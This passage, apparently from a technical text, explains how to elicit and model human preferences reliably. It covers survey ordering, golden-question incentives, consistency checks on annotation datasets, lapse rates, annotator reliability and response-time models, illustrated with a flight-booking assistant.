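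Asking important questions early helps get them answered before people tire or leave. The method in *Dynamic Question Ordering in Online Surveys* (2016) picks each new question by weighing the expected usefulness of the answer against the burden of asking, so anyone who breaks off has already given the most useful answers. However, the assistant can't both shuffle its questions and always ask the important ones first. Early questions can also affect later answers, which *SurveyMan* (2014) lists as a threat to a survey's validity. If the assistant always opens with price, the traveller may still be thinking about money when it asks about layovers.

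An option to skip lets a tired person avoid making up an answer, but people who could have answered with a little thought will use it too. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) cite earlier findings that longer online surveys bring more "don't know" answers and more people giving up partway. A missing answer usually does less harm than a false one, as long as the assistant treats it as missing.

Discarding very fast answers may remove some of the clearest preferences along with the careless clicks, because a traveller who knows exactly what they want will also answer quickly. In the meeting survey, removing responses that took less than four seconds lowered the share of people giving top marks on both questions by 14 percentage points. But in the Setswana study, quick labels were no more likely to cause disagreement than slow ones.

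The remaining option is to make each question easier. Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, built a labelling tool that shows the instructions next to each item and blocks invalid labels. Users reported less mental effort than with a spreadsheet and took no longer, but the study had only ten users.

### Paying for effort

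These measures make careful answering easier, but an annotator who is paid the same for clicking at random has no financial reason to answer carefully. Companies can hide questions with known answers, which researchers call golden questions, among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus for correct answers to them.

We can use a model from *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) to see how the bonus changes an annotator's best choice. The annotator reads a share η of the questions carefully and guesses the rest. Suppose there are two hidden questions, which careful readers always get right. The chance of getting one right is then η + (1 − η)/2 = (1 + η)/2, and the chance of getting both right is ((1 + η)/2)². Suppose also that the effort of careful reading is equivalent to a cost of $0.75 × η², so each extra bit of attention is more tiring than the last. The table shows the expected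 bonus minus this cost.

| Share read carefully (η) | Cost of effort | Chance of bonus | Gain with no bonus | Gain with $1 bonus | Gain with $1.50 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.00 | 25% | $0.00 | $0.25 | $0.38 |
| 0.25 | $0.05 | 39% | −$0.05 | $0.34 | $0.54 |
| 0.50 | $0.19 | 56% | −$0.19 | $0.38 | $0.66 |
| 0.75 | $0.42 | 77% | −$0.42 | $0.34 | $0.73 |
| 1 | $0.75 | 100% | −$0.75 | $0.25 | $0.75 |

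An annotator who cares only about average earnings and effort does best by reading none of the questions if there is no bonus, half of them if the bonus is $1, and all of them if it is $1.50.

Hidden check questions work only if they look like the others, since otherwise the annotator can answer the checks carefully and guess on the rest. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) hired 90 people to pick the safer of two chatbot replies nine times. Two of the nine questions were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the checks looked like ordinary questions. Those who passed were right on 92.2% of the other seven questions, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. For the other 45, the checks openly told people which reply to select, and the gap was smaller, with 90.3% for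 those who passed and 83.3% for those who failed.

The disguised checks were therefore somewhat better at identifying careful annotators. The experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone had the chance to earn it.

Adding hidden questions makes the test more precise, but annotators can respond by making less effort. If the pass mark is 80 out of 100, someone who would normally score 95 can do just enough to be fairly sure of passing. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that, because of this, the chance of a good annotator missing the bonus falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of hidden questions, whereas it would fall exponentially if effort were fixed. Going from 25 questions to 100 would therefore cut the chance by a factor of about 2.4. Liu, Wang and colleagues find that paying in proportion to the number of checks passed approaches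 the ideal outcome faster than paying a single bonus.

### When no answer is correct

The bonus rewards attention only because careful readers agree on the answers. If they match the company's answer key just 60% of the time, reading a hidden question carefully raises the chance of getting it right from 50% to 60%. With a $1 bonus, the annotator's best choice then drops from reading half the questions to reading about 7% of them. If careful readers split evenly, reading does not improve the odds, so the annotator should guess every answer, however large the bonus is.

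Answers about preferences often can't be checked for accuracy. An assistant helping a traveller choose flights has no answer key for whether the traveller should value an hour at $20 or $60, and a bonus for matching a set answer would pay the traveller to guess what the assistant expects. The assistant could include a pair of flights that are identical except that one is cheaper and faster. Choosing the worse flight would suggest inattention, but choosing the better one shows only that the traveller was attentive to an easy question.

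Comparing annotators with an expert has a similar weakness, because a careful annotator may disagree with the expert. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how many answers a company would have to check to tell fully careful annotators from less careful ones. In three of the four preference datasets they examined, most comparisons were close calls, and the company would need to check 100 to 500 answers per annotator, even under ideal conditions. With that much checking, it might as well pay the experts to do the labelling. Some payment schemes reward truthful opinions without an answer key, but Liu, Wang and colleagues propose the simpler check of asking annotators some questions twice to see whether their answers stay the same.

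## Checking whether the answers measure a preference

Asking a question twice can show whether someone has a preference at all, as well as whether they were paying attention. Suppose the assistant asks whether the traveller would rather fly on an Airbus or a Boeing. A traveller who is paying attention but has never thought about it will probably tap one anyway, since the screen offers two buttons. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude.

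The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found a low correlation between earlier and later answers on several issues. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take this as a sign that many respondents had no stable attitude to measure. They add that people answer such questions to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that answers change a lot when a survey offers "I don't know".

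A constructed preference, which the person forms while answering, carries some information about what they want because they are weighing things that matter to them, while a non-attitude carries none. A single answer isn't enough for the assistant to distinguish either from a settled view.

### Four checks

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for the same preference more than once, under different conditions.

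1. Repeat a question later without changing it. At least 20 other questions should come in between, so that people don't simply remember what they said, and a separate session is better still. A different answer suggests a non-attitude.
2. Ask the question again in other words. Both versions must ask for the same thing. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" are not a fair pair, because the second adds a requirement. If a fair rewording changes the answer, the person may be constructing the preference on the spot.
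3. Reverse the order of the options. A traveller who picks the flight on the left both times probably isn't comparing flights, which suggests satisficing.
4. Ask related questions. Someone who would pay $50 to save two hours on one trip but not $20 to save three hours on another may have no settled idea of what an hour is worth. Or the two trips may differ in a way the assistant hasn't asked about.

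The first check is cheap for a company that buys ratings in bulk. If 10,000 ratings cost $0.50 each, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. But judging any one person takes a fair number of repeats. Someone who picks the better flight 88% of the time gives the same answer twice 79% of the time, while someone who guesses does so 50% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15–20 repeats per person. With 20 repeats and a pass mark of 14 matching answers, about 6% of guessers would pass and about 11% of the reliable people would fail.

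A traveller booking one trip won't answer 20 questions twice. The assistant might be able to repeat one or two, but a guesser is only about 2.4 times as likely as the reliable traveller to change their answer to a repeated question. The assistant should use those repeats on the trade-off that decides the booking.

Repeating a question also can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a traveller choosing between flights whose utilities differ by 0.2 picks the better one 55% of the time, so gives the same answer twice only 50.5% of the time. This hardly matters for choosing between those two flights, since either will do, but it would matter if the assistant concluded that the traveller doesn't care about price.

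### Looking for contradictions in existing data

Ghafouri and colleagues searched for contradictions in two public datasets. One was PRISM, the collection of chatbot conversations and ratings described earlier. People rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a score from 1 to 100, which they did not see (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). The other was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI assistant on a scale from 0 to 100.

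Neither dataset was built for these checks, so the researchers used a program to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

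Some people's ratings contradict each other by a wide margin. One person in PRISM rated the same exchange, in which the user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100. One person in PluriHarms gave 100 to a request for instructions on running a nuclear reactor dangerously while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs of requests to be equivalent, but 16.7% of the paired ratings for them were more than 30 points apart.

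The overall rates are harder to interpret. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies. In the other 71, people scored two different replies and may have had good reason to score them differently. Even identical replies did not always appear under the same conditions. PRISM showed up to four models' replies to an opening message side by side, then two replies from one model at each later turn. A plain greeting might deserve a lower score next to a friendlier one. Two of the three "Hello" scores could also have come from the same screen, which would make them a poor test of stability over time.

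The paper also reports the median person's share of inconsistent pairs in each dataset. This is 36.7% in PluriHarms, close to the pooled rate, but 56.4% in PRISM, nearly three times the pooled rate. The pooled rate gives more weight to people with more pairs. If two people have two pairs each and contradict themselves on one, while a third has 96 pairs and contradicts themselves on ten, the pooled rate is 12% and the median is 50%. The PRISM median may also come from a different set of pairs, since an appendix reports a wider search that found 43,933 similar pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. Neither the pooled rate nor the median measures how often people change their answer to a repeated question.

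Ghafouri and colleagues then judged the cause of each of the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the message, the reply and the model were all the same. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes (57%), 14 to constructed preferences (32%), four to faults in the measurement, such as people not reading the reply, and one to a real but unsettled view. These percentages apply only to inconsistent ratings, not to ratings in general, because the researchers chose pairs whose scores disagreed.

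The labels are also partly circular. All 18 contradictions about greetings and other generic messages were labelled non-attitudes, but the researchers had decided that such messages give people nothing to have a preference about. That seems fair for "Hello", though it is an assumption about the content, not a result drawn from the scores.

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice. Its 673 pairs of ratings come from just seven pairs of requests, and in four of those seven, the researchers themselves thought one request was more harmful than the other. According to the appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of ratings differed in the direction the researchers expected, so the people who gave those ratings were noticing a real difference.

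Even the three "equivalent" pairs may not be equally harmful. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request on the same topic, from harmless to plainly harmful, so two similar requests could be versions that were meant to differ in harm. Raters scored one of the reactor requests 15 points higher than the other on average, which suggests that many of them saw a difference. This doesn't explain how one person could give 100 and 0, but it makes 16.7% an uncertain estimate of how often wording alone changes a judgment.

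### Do consistent people judge differently?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half, and they conclude that inconsistency makes the average judgment more permissive. If inconsistency were random, removing the inconsistent raters would leave the average rating about the same.

But they had no repeated questions, so they measured consistency by grouping the requests by topic and comparing how much a person's scores varied within a topic with how much they varied within random groups of the same size. Suppose five requests about privacy range from innocent to plainly illegal. One person scores them 88, 90, 90, 92 and 95, and another scores them 10, 30, 50, 75 and 95. If the two people's scores vary equally across all the requests, the first person counts as more consistent, although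 the second may be paying attention to the details. So the result could mean that consistent people are stricter, or that people who condemn a whole topic look consistent.

The paper also reports that filtering out highly inconsistent people flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. This figure comes from a simulation in which five people rate each request and the majority decides whether it scores above or below 50. In the appendix, the numbers are smaller. Compared with drawing the five people from everyone, drawing them from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and drawing them from the less consistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28 changes, or 18.7%, which may be where the published figure comes from. Filtering out inconsistent people would produce only the first 17, or 11%.

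Verdicts in this dataset also flip easily. Li and colleagues wanted borderline cases, so they aimed for 64% of the requests to fall in the middle three of the 11 harm levels.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves a reward model, the program that learns from ratings how to score a chatbot's replies, and they call this an open question. Filtering could make the reward model worse if the people it removes hold a more permissive view that they would defend on reflection.

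### Inattention or no opinion?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that the contradictions arise because people weren't paying attention. They report that the contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases sensibly, and vary with the content and wording of the item, which simple carelessness would not explain.

The first part of the reply is right but limited. PluriHarms included three checks that told people to give a score within a stated range, and Li and colleagues excluded eight of 108 participants for failing any of them. The remaining 100 gave clearly harmful requests an average of 92 and clearly harmless ones an average of 7. But the task took about 65 minutes, and someone could pass all three checks while giving some of the other 150 ratings without paying attention. The second part is less convincing, since people may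 also skim more when the content is dull or technical. In PRISM, one person gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message, and the researchers suspect that this person hadn't read it the first time. Skimming could also explain the "Hello" scores.

People also contradict themselves when nobody is asking about preferences. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) had annotators tag errors in descriptions of 30 video clips and later tag the same descriptions again. In Italian, their agreement with themselves, measured by kappa, was 0.66 for English-sounding phrasing but only 0.19 for missing names. Whether a name is missing is hardly a matter of taste, so low agreement of this kind probably comes from overlooking things. (The second figure rests on only 26 tags.)

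In a study of repeated moral choices, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found that people who took longer to answer gave slightly less stable answers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if rushing caused the instability. Inattention and missing opinions probably both contribute to contradictory answers, but we can't tell from existing data how much each contributes. Researchers could test this by paying some people for attention, as in the golden-question schemes, giving others an "I don't know" button, and comparing how many contradictions each change removed.

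### Studies that repeat questions on purpose

Keswani and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and showed six of the choices twice in every session, shuffling the details and the sides so that people would not recognise them. Among the 404 people who completed three to five sessions, spread over up to two weeks, answers differed from the person's usual choice 6–20% of the time, compared with about 34–38% for someone guessing. Most people therefore had a preference to report, even about an unfamiliar and difficult subject. But this was a diligent group, because the researchers kept only those of the 1,410 participants who passed every attention check and came back at least twice.

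Choices with more trade-offs were less stable. Some people also came to rely more on the factor they cared about most. They may have been clarifying their views, or simplifying the task because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that one can seldom tell which from their choices alone.

A much smaller retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found less stability. People compared pairs of chatbot replies to questions from their own past conversations. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again and preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They stuck with their choice 74% of the time (34 of 46) when they had first called the reply "much better", and 59% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". We would expect this difference if people make more mistakes on close calls, but with so few cases it could be chance.

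The steadiest answers come from another small check. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate the similarity of pairs of chatbot replies on a five-point scale. Each person rated three pairs a second time, with the replies swapped and at least 12 other items in between. Of the 24 repeated pairs, 16 got the same rating for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. But people were judging similarity, not which reply they liked, and they may have remembered some of the pairs.

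The travel assistant should record how strongly the traveller prefers a flight as well as which one they pick. If the answer changes a few days later, that is more worrying when the traveller first said "much better" than when they said "slightly better".

### What consistency can't show

Someone can pass every check and still mislead the agent if they read the question differently from other people. To one person a "helpful" reply is informative, to another it is emotionally supportive, and to a third it is one they can act on. If each person rates replies consistently, their scores will look like a stable difference in values, even though the three are answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing people about how they read the question, or testing statistically whether a question works differently for different groups. More simply, if the traveller says they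 want a "convenient" flight, the assistant can ask whether that means fewer stops or a better departure time.

Consistent answers can also be lies. The colleague who claims that the short flight is worth 5, when it is worth 1, can repeat that answer whatever the wording or order of the questions, and will then look more reliable than an honest traveller who is still making up their mind.

Very high consistency can suggest that a program wrote the answers. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared one person's annotations of several myths, made months apart, with repeated runs of language models. The person divided the texts in much the same places each time but changed the labels on the parts, whereas the models showed no such regular pattern. Shvets proposes that labels as stable as the divisions may be a sign that a model did the work. This is only a suggestion, because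 the study had one human reader, but companies that pay for human answers do have to consider the possibility.

### Deciding what to do with an answer

When an answer fails a check, discarding or rewording the question is usually better than removing the person, since someone with no view about aircraft makers may be quite sure about layovers. In the PluriHarms analysis, the inconsistency measure varied about four and a half times as much between topics as between people, although some of that may reflect how varied the requests on each topic were. Age, education, politics and similar traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so a company couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent people in advance.

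Dropping an answer makes sense when it probably carries no information. If it carries some, the agent can give it less weight, using the reliability estimates described in the next section. The table lists likely causes, which the agent should confirm with another question when there is time.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Widely different answers to an identical question about something trivial | Non-attitude | Drop the answers and stop asking |
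| Different answers to an identical question when the options are close | Weak preference, with ordinary slips | Keep, but down-weight |
| The answer changes with a fair rewording | Constructed preference | Reword, show both versions together, and down-weight until the answer settles |
| The same position wins after the options swap places | Satisficing | Drop the answers, then shorten the session |
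| A high score for an obvious failure, such as a reply that repeats the question | Inattention or a misread scale | Drop the answer and reword the instructions |
| Answers to related questions conflict on something the person cares about | Unsettled view, or a factor the agent has missed | Keep, and ask what differs between the cases |
| Answers are stable within a session but change between sessions | New circumstances or a change of mind | Keep the newer answers, down-weight the older ones, and ask why |
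| Stable answers that rest on an unusual reading of the question | A different meaning for a word such as "helpful" | Reword, and keep the old answers only under the person's own meaning |
| Stable answers that would benefit the person at someone else's expense | A real preference or a strategic answer | Keep for now, since more repeats can't settle it |

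## Modelling random mistakes

To give an unreliable answer less weight, the agent needs an estimate of how unreliable it is. The basic Bradley–Terry model allows for mistakes when two options are nearly equal in value, but not for accidental taps on easy questions.

### Adding a lapse rate

The simplest repair is to assume that a share ε of the answers, the lapse rate, are random:

P(A over B) = (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−β(uA − uB))) + ε/2

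Suppose ε is 0.2. A traveller who cares most about time now chooses the short flight with probability 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.1, or about 0.80. One who cares most about price chooses it with probability 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.1, or about 0.20. One choice of the short flight therefore raises the agent's belief in "time matters most" from 0.50 to 0.80, instead of to 0.88.

Lapses matter more when the question is easy. If the utilities differ by 6 instead of 2, a single answer shifts the odds by a factor of about 400 in the model without lapses, so one stray tap would cancel three correct answers to the original question. With a 20% lapse rate, no single answer can shift the odds by more than a factor of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1).

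*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) discusses an even simpler model, in which people give the wrong answer with a fixed probability η, whatever the options are. This is equivalent to a lapse rate of 2η in someone who otherwise never errs, since half of all random answers are right. In a more cautious version, each question has its own error rate, and the agent assumes only that none exceeds some ceiling below one half. Bradley–Terry mistakes also satisfy this assumption, as long as no two options are almost equal.

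### Ties and skips

If the traveller likes two flights equally, a forced choice produces a random answer. A "no preference" button avoids this, but the agent's model must then include the probability of a tie. In Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities of choosing A, declaring a tie and choosing B are proportional to exp(d/2), ν and exp(−d/2). Here d is β times A's advantage in utility, and ν sets how readily the person declares a tie. With ν = 1 and d = 2, the traveller picks the better flight 67% of the time, declares a tie 24% of the time and picks the worse flight 9% of the time. With ν = 1 and d = 0, the traveller gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

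In the travel example, a tie is equally likely whether time or price matters most, so it leaves the agent's belief at 0.50. A tie becomes useful if the agent considers a third hypothesis, that the traveller is indifferent between the two flights. If all three hypotheses start at 0.33, a tie raises the probability of indifference to 0.41. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) discard ties when they train programs on people's choices, but suggest that ties could serve as evidence of small differences in preference.

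When a person skips a question, the agent has to consider why. If tired travellers skip at the same rate whatever they want, the agent can ignore the skip. But suppose people who care most about price are embarrassed by it and skip questions about money 30% of the time, compared with 10% for everyone else. Skipping a money question then raises the agent's belief that price matters most to the person from 0.50 to 0.75.

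### Estimating β and ε from repeated questions

Someone who picks the better option with probability p, independently each time, gives the same answer twice with probability a = p² + (1 − p)². The agent can observe a and work backwards:

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

In *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, Chen and Liu (2026) cite evidence that people are consistent in 75–85% of risky choices on average. If all the questions were equally hard, this would mean people pick the option they prefer about 85–92% of the time.

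A single such figure can't show whether the mistakes come from close calls or from lapses. The table compares a traveller who never lapses but has a lower β with one who has a higher β and lapses on 20% of questions.

| Utility gap | Picks the better flight (β = 0.7, ε = 0) | Picks the better flight (β = 1, ε = 0.2) | Same answer twice (β = 0.7, ε = 0) | Same answer twice (β = 1, ε = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
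| 0.5 | 59% | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 68% | 69% |
| 6 | 99% | 90% | 97% | 82% |

On close and middling questions, the two are practically indistinguishable. They differ on easy questions, where close-call mistakes almost disappear and lapses remain. The assistant could therefore repeat a few questions in which one flight is both cheaper and faster. If the answers agree 82% of the time, the formula gives p = 0.90, which suggests a lapse rate of about 0.2. The assistant can then use this estimate of ε to estimate β from the closer pairs. However, the traveller who lapses would give only about two wrong answers to 20 easy questions, so an estimate from one person will be rough.

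Repetition still can't separate β from the scale of the utilities, because choices depend only on their product. The lapse rate doesn't have this problem, since changing the scale doesn't move the 90% ceiling. The usual remedy is to fix the scale in advance. Chen and Liu set the worst outcome's utility to 0 and the best outcome's to 1, then estimate the utilities and the size of the errors together from choices between lotteries. They also assume that more money is never worse and that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. In tests with a simulated decision-maker, adding these assumptions worked better than using the choices alone.

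Fixing the scale is harmless when the agent serves one person. It becomes a problem with the two colleagues who travel together, because the agent adds their utilities. If it gives both a range from 0 to 1, it assumes that they care equally about the outcome.

### A separate reliability for each person

Some people answer more carefully than others, so using a single ε for everyone gives careless answers too much weight. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the right answers, using the example of doctors who classify the same patients. The method starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority view, and measures how often each person departs from it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to people who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. It estimates a separate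 rate for each kind of mistake, since a doctor might often rate sick patients as healthy but seldom the reverse.

Suppose three annotators judge which of two chatbot replies has fewer factual errors. One of them is right 90% of the time and chooses reply A. The other two are right 60% of the time and choose reply B. The odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, so A is the better reply with probability 0.80, although the majority chose B.

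This method assumes that one answer is right for everyone, which suits factual questions but not taste. The travel assistant should therefore estimate each traveller's utilities separately, and judge their reliability by whether they give the same answer when a question is repeated. Because each traveller will answer few repeated questions, the assistant can start from values of β and ε typical of earlier travellers and adjust them as answers come in.

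### When mistakes are not independent

The calculations so far assume that mistakes are independent. Suppose the traveller answers five questions and chooses the short flight every time. With β = 1, the belief in "time matters most" rises above 0.999 if there are no lapses, and also if there is a 20% lapse rate and the lapses are independent.

But in all five questions, the short flight was on the left. Suppose the agent allows a 10% chance that the traveller always clicks left, whatever the flights are. The table shows the probability of the five answers under each hypothesis.

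| | Time matters most | Price matters most |
|---|---|---|
| If the traveller compares the flights | 0.8808⁵ = 0.530 | 0.1192⁵ = 0.00002 |
| If the traveller always clicks left | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted 90% and 10% | 0.9 × 0.530 + 0.1 = 0.577 | 0.9 × 0.00002 + 0.1 = 0.100 |

The belief in "time matters most" is now 0.577 / (0.577 + 0.100), or about 0.85. More left clicks lower it, to 0.78 after ten in a row and 0.63 after twenty. A traveller who really compared the flights would have made a mistake or two by then, so an unbroken run increasingly suggests a habit of clicking left.

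The assistant can avoid the problem by varying the position. Suppose it shows the short flight on the left three times and on the right twice. Someone who always clicks left would choose the short flight three times and the cheap one twice. If the traveller chooses the short flight all five times, the assistant can rule out the habit, and its belief that time matters most returns to above 0.999. If the traveller clicks left all five times, the assistant becomes 95% sure of the habit, and its belief that time matters most stays close to even, at 0.52. An assistant that ignored the possibility of a habit would have counted three short choices against two cheap ones and arrived at 0.88.

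Tossing a coin for each question would usually work too, but in one session out of 16 it would put the short flight on the same side all five times. With so few questions, balancing the positions and shuffling only their order is safer.

### Response time as a second signal

The time someone takes to choose can help show how strong a preference is. Most research on this uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero and moves randomly up and down, with a steady drift towards the better option. The drift v equals the difference in utility. The person chooses A when the total reaches an upper boundary b, and B when it reaches −b. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, set out the two formulas that follow from this:

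P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

average time = (b/v) × tanh(bv)

The first is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 2b, so a person who waits for more evidence is more reliable. The second gives shorter times for larger differences in utility. The table uses β = 1 and scales time so that choosing between two equally good flights takes ten seconds on average.

| Utility gap | Chance of picking the better flight | Average time |
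|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 seconds |
| 2 | 88% | 7.6 seconds |
| 4 | 98% | 4.8 seconds |
| 6 | 99.8% | 3.3 seconds |
| 12 | 99.999% | 1.7 seconds |

The traveller almost never errs when the gap is 6 or 12, so it is hard to tell the two gaps apart from choices alone. But the average response time at a gap of 12 is half that at a gap of 6. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for the same reason, the error in estimating utilities from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the utilities, while their method using response times keeps the growth polynomial.

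Response times can also separate β from the scale of utility. A cautious traveller with a mild preference (b = 1, v = 1) and a hasty one with a stronger preference (b = 0.5, v = 2) both pick the better flight 88% of the time, but the cautious one takes four times as long. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times can recover both the boundary and the scale of utility, which choices alone cannot. The proof relies on the model's assumption that the evidence is equally noisy for everyone.

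In our two-hypothesis example, response time adds no information. In this model it depends only on the boundary and the size of the gap, and the gap is 2 whether time or price matters most. Response time becomes useful when the agent also considers travellers with milder or stronger views.

Response times are especially useful when an agent pools answers from people who differ. Suppose two travellers would each gain 2 from taking the short flight instead of the cheap one, and a third would lose 6. The cheap flight is better on average, but if all three answer with β = 1, they choose the short flight 59% of the time. An agent that fits one Bradley–Terry model to the pooled choices would therefore rank the short flight first. The third traveller's stronger preference would show in their quicker decisions. Echenique and colleagues (2026) prove that their method converges on the true average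 even if each person is anonymous and answers only once, as long as everyone has the same boundary.

### Does it work with real people?

The 2025 paper by Echenique and colleagues used data from 100 people who chose between a smaller sum now and $10 later, a trade-off between money and time much like the traveller's. For each person, the researchers fitted models with and without response times to about 100 choices, then predicted the remaining 40 or so. The error rate was 6.3% with response times and 7.5% without, a difference of about half a question per person. Estimated patience was also higher with response times for almost 90% of people.

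The 2026 paper pooled the same data as if the participants were anonymous, then compared the resulting relative weights on money and delay with the average of the weights fitted to each person separately. The standard method and the method using response times both came very close to this average, but the one using response times came closer.

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026), a small language model predicted food choices using data from 42 people. When it saw 16 choices from people who were not in its training data, it predicted their other choices correctly 63.1% of the time without response times and 70.5% of the time when it also had response times. Sun and colleagues also prove that choices alone are not enough for this kind of adaptation, but the proof covers only a simplified one-layer network and does not show that the choices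 lack the necessary information.

One set of simulations suggests that using response times can make a model less accurate for the kinds of people it was trained on. Accuracy for those people fell from 92.5% to 90.5%, although for unfamiliar kinds of people it rose from 69.4% to 87.5%.

*ResponseRank* assumes less about how decisions work. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains a program to predict larger utility gaps for the faster ones. It compares response times only within the same person, so reading quickly doesn't count as having strong views. With simulated response times, it matched the standard Bradley–Terry method using 61–83% of the data.

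Using response times to measure preference strength did not work on real data from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot replies. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is because the workers also had to rate and justify their choices, which added to the recorded times. Using the level of agreement among four annotators on each comparison worked much better, raising the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points.

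So the encouraging results with real people come from short, simple choices about money and food, while the failure was in a task with a lot of reading and writing. (Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on images, but with simulated response times.) Choosing between two flights by fare and duration is closer to the simple tasks, so response times may well help the travel assistant. They would probably help less if the user had to read a page of baggage rules for each flight.

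### Distraction and haste

Even in a simple task, a traveller who stops to answer the phone will seem to find the choice difficult, and one who is in a hurry will seem to have strong preferences. The method in Echenique and colleagues' 2026 paper may be particularly sensitive to haste, because it estimates the common boundary mainly from the fastest answers. They show that if people's boundaries differ, the method estimates the lowest one, which belongs to the least cautious person.

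Time spent reading the options also distorts the estimate. The researchers can correct for this delay if it is the same for every answer, but a varying delay is much harder to handle.

Mistakes can also be faster than correct answers, particularly in difficult tasks. Psychologists explain this by assuming that the running total can start closer to one boundary, so the person sometimes reaches the wrong one quickly. Echenique and colleagues (2025) prove that their method still works if these head starts average zero. A traveller who leans towards the left-hand flight breaks this condition if the short flight is always on the left, but shuffling the positions restores it.

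Guessing is a bigger problem, because it can reverse the meaning of a quick answer. Suppose 20% of answers are guesses, and half of those guesses take less than two seconds, while only 10% of considered answers are that quick. Then 56% of the quick answers are guesses. A quick choice of the short flight should raise the belief in "time matters most" only to 0.67, while a slower choice should raise it to 0.83.

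The agent can tell quick guesses from clear preferences by repeating a few of the quickly answered questions with the flights on opposite sides.

### Allowing a fixed share of wrong answers

An agent can also work without probabilities, by keeping every set of preferences that fits the answers and choosing the option with the best worst-case result across them. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, use this approach to work out how much money someone should hold against a possible financial loss. They choose each question so that its answer should rule out roughly half of the remaining preferences.

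If the agent assumes that every answer is correct, one mistaken tap can rule out the truth, as with the exact assistant in the flight experiments. One approach, which goes back to Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013), lets a fixed share of the answers be wrong. Suppose the traveller says yes to paying $20, $40 or $50 to save an hour, but no to $30 and $90. No single value of an hour fits all five answers. If the agent allows one of them to be wrong, only values between $50 and $90 remain.

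The agent now compares the two London flights, one taking four hours for $450 and the other nine hours for $150. If it converts the traveller's time into dollars, the worst case is that an hour is worth $90. The short flight then costs $810 in total and the long one $960, so the agent books the short flight.

But the agent could just as well convert the fares into hours. The worst case is then $50 an hour, at which the short flight comes to 13 hours in total and the cheap one to 12, so the agent books the cheap flight. The worst case therefore depends on the scale the agent uses for utility, and the traveller's choices can't determine that scale. Here it is safer to compare how much the traveller could lose by each booking. The short flight could turn out worse by at most $50, or one hour, and the cheap flight by up to $150, or an hour and 40 minutes, so the agent books the short flight whichever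 unit it uses.

This approach needs no prior or estimate of β, and the wrong answers don't have to be independent, but it does need a limit on how many there are. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, two or more of the five will be wrong about 8% of the time, and an agent that allows for only one wrong answer may then exclude the traveller's true value. A higher limit makes this less likely but rules out fewer values. A limit of one or two wouldn't protect the agent from someone who always clicks left, since all five answers could then be meaningless.

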